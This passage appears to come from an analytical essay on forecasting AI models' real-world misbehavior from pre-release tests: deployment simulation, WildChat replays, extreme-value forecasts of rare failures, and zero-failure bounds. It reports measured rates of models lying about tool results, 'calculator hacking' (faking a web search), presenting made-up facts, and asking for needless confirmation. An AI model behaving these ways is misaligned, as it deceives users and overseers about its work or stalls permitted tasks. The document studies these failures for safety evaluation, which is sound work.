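Deployment simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

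The comparison is a little unfair to Challenging Prompts. Three of its six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0% on the test, so it predicted no change and Williams and colleagues counted that as wrong. Without extremism, Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10, compared with 9 out of 10 for the other method. Still, a test that every model passes is of no use for predicting changes, so the extremism misses also reflect a real weakness of the method.

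The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Over 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 would also have worked well. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation with the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change, and both have a median error of about 1.5.

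Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change, and the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score. It did better than estimates from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the real rates, so they do not treat this result as confirmation.

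The next table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
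| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools succeeded in predicting a threefold increase that nobody could have inferred from the old rate. The worst failure was the forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would become six times rarer, but it became three times more common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A developer who relied on this forecast would have thought the problem nearly solved.

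The simulation was more accurate than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Grouping the categories this way favors the simulation, because the assumption of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in all of the first 11. A developer also cannot group them this way before release, when nobody knows which rates will change.

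The search for new kinds of misbehavior has had one success. In retrospect, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behavior.

### Environment error and prompt-shift error

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different prompts, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. The error in the forecast is then the product of two ratios:

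forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations / real rate).

The first ratio on the right is the prompt-shift error, since the model and the simulation are the same and only the conversations differ. The second is the environment error, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same and only the surroundings differ. If one ratio is 2 and the other is ½, the errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

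The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its software but can't control what users will ask. But it also shows that a model can behave very differently on the same conversations because of technical details that don't appear in the results.

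Rates also change while a model is in use. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI was updating system prompts. The effect of training that halves a rate could therefore be hard to see by simply comparing the weeks before and after release. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations, which should reduce the prompt-shift error.

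The environment is hardest to copy when the model uses tools, because a task may depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' replies. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past replies and read-only access to some services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the tool simulator had none of this help.

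In simulations of its own past tasks, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones. Forecasting the behavior of a new model is harder, because it may take actions with no counterpart in the original run.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Researchers outside the large companies have no private traffic to sample, so Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also tried the method with WildChat, the public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last response to 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The researchers also tried to predict which of two models would show less of a given misbehavior in use, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

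WildChat is therefore good enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but poor for measuring the effect of safety training. A forecast that is off by a factor of 2.4 can't reliably detect a twofold improvement unless the errors before and after training are similar enough to cancel.

The forecasts were much worse for behavior that involves tools or long tasks. In a related analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in six such categories as in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for that figure, because the average error in the same analysis for all eight categories of misalignment, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. The average could not be that low if the typical error in the six were 37 times as large.

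Poor forecasts for tool use are unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in real use, so old conversations can reveal a new model's behavior when that behavior doesn't need a long task to appear.

Outside researchers usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it mattered most for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's doubts. The error there roughly tripled.

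### Forecasting rare failures

A sample of n conversations reveals little about failures much rarer than one in n. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but a service with a billion conversations would produce it about 100 times.

Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures from prompts that have not yet caused any. They estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability p, its chance of producing the failure in one response, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), that rises with p. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They extend the line to predict the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set, then convert that score back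 to a probability. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line, since the largest values from many distributions follow this pattern.

The method has an implication for safety training that Jones and colleagues did not study. Suppose that training reduces the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in 1,000 from 10% to 1%. Suppose also that the fitted lines before and after training have the same slope, at which −ln p shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The next table extends both lines.

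| Number of prompts | Worst prompt before training | Worst prompt after training | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 32 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 22% | 4.6% | 4.6 |
| 100,000 | 36% | 13% | 2.8 |

The same training looks like a thirtyfold improvement in a test with 100 prompts and a threefold improvement in deployment with 100,000. As the number of prompts grows, the probability of at least one failure rises toward 100% both with and without the training, so the ratio between the two probabilities falls toward 1. The average failure rate doesn't change in this way, but the probability of at least one failure is what matters if an attacker needs only one success.

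Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 questions, and they used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Over all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, was too low 72% of the time.

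A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by far more. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line depends on only ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can change its slope a lot.

The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. It corrects for the larger number of prompts in deployment but not for different kinds of prompts, and attackers who learn from their failures will change what they send. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test, because checking them at the scale of a real service would take millions or billions of queries.

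Later methods need fewer responses to measure rare failures, but they still rely on this assumption. Angell and colleagues can estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, but only for a prompt that the tester has already chosen. Their method does not estimate how often users send such a prompt.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often prompts drawn from an artificial distribution cause extremely long or repetitive responses. The method breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. If 10% of prompts cause a long response, 10% of those cause a very long one, and 10% of those cause an extreme one, the probability of an extreme response is 0.1%. The tester never has to wait for an event that rare, and the method needed as few as 200 responses. But the results varied substantially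 with the artificial distribution used, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their estimates do not describe how common the behavior is in deployment.

### What zero failures can show

After successful safety training, a model may not fail a test at all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

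1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If a model has no failures on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. For a test with 2,100 prompts, the largest of eight that Kaur reviewed, the bound is 0.14%.

The next table gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate gets a perfect score.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
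|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Kaur argues against dismissing perfect scores altogether. Suppose a model failed on 1% of prompts, and a developer wants to know whether training has at least halved that rate. A perfect score on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the rate is now 0.5% as if it is still 1%, so it is strong evidence that the rate has fallen. If the old rate was 0.1%, the same score is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate has halved as if it hasn't changed, so it is almost no evidence.

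The upper bound of 0.57% also limits what a developer can say about the reduction factor. If the baseline rate was 10%, no failures in 520 responses implies a factor of at least 17. If the baseline rate was 0.5%, it was already below the upper bound, so the perfect score doesn't show that training helped.

These calculations treat every response as an independent trial. Prompts that share a template provide less information than the same number of independent prompts, so the true upper bound is higher. Kaur also points out that an expert who tries a hundred attacks, adapting each to the result of the last, has run only one trial.

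One such trial can still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts, all without a failure, to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But this calculation is valid only if the developer has measured how often the attackers succeed against models known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report this.

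The upper bound holds only for prompts like those in the test. In Kaur's extreme case, a model always fails on one kind of prompt, which makes up almost none of the test but nearly all of real use. In a milder case from OpenAI's figures, the failure rate on the Challenging Prompts for nonviolent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4, but in real traffic it fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 cases per 100,000 responses. Extrapolating from the test, Williams and colleagues estimated 0.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, which was too low by a factor of 16, whereas deployment simulation gave 12.0.

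Reweighting makes the uncertainty matter more for common types of prompt. If a model has no failures on 1,000 ordinary requests, the upper bound on its failure rate for such requests is 0.3%. If ordinary requests make up 98.9% of use, as in the invented example at the start, they could still account for up to 296 failures per 100,000 responses, more than the total from all types before training.

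### Forecasting the effect of one intervention

All these forecasts are for whole models, so even a perfect forecast of GPT-5.4's failure rate wouldn't show how much its safety training contributed. No published study appears to have forecast what a single safety intervention would do in real use and then checked the forecast.

OpenAI's work on its October 2025 update for users in distress comes closest to predicting the effect of safety fine-tuning in deployment, but the company measured that effect on real traffic after release. It also made other changes around the same time, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models, so the improvement may not come from the training alone.

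A later update has even less evidence from real use, with no rates for real traffic. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training that helps the model notice risks that build up slowly, together with short notes that carry warnings from one conversation to the next. On difficult tests with long conversations, safe responses "improved by 50%" for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

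It doesn't give the starting rates either, so readers can't even work out by what factor failures fell on the tests. If safe responses rose by half from 60% to 90%, failures fell by a factor of 4. If they rose by half from 30% to 45%, failures fell by a factor of only 1.3.

Developers could already make a proper forecast by replaying the same sample of recent conversations with two versions of a model that differ only in safety training, then comparing the failure rates. Part of the error from the simulated environment would probably cancel in the comparison. For example, if the simulation halves the measured rate of a behavior for both versions, the factor by which safety training reduces that behavior is still correct.

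A developer would need about 235,000 responses from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 failures per 100,000 responses. OpenAI could collect a sample this large, since it used about 700,000 conversations to check its forecasts for GPT-5.4.

Replaying recorded conversations would measure only the training's effect on the next response, because the earlier responses come from the old model. The trained model might have calmed a distressed user ten messages earlier and prevented the dangerous moment in the recording. To measure that benefit, the developer could randomly assign users to the old or the trained model over the same period, which would also keep changes in traffic from distorting the comparison.
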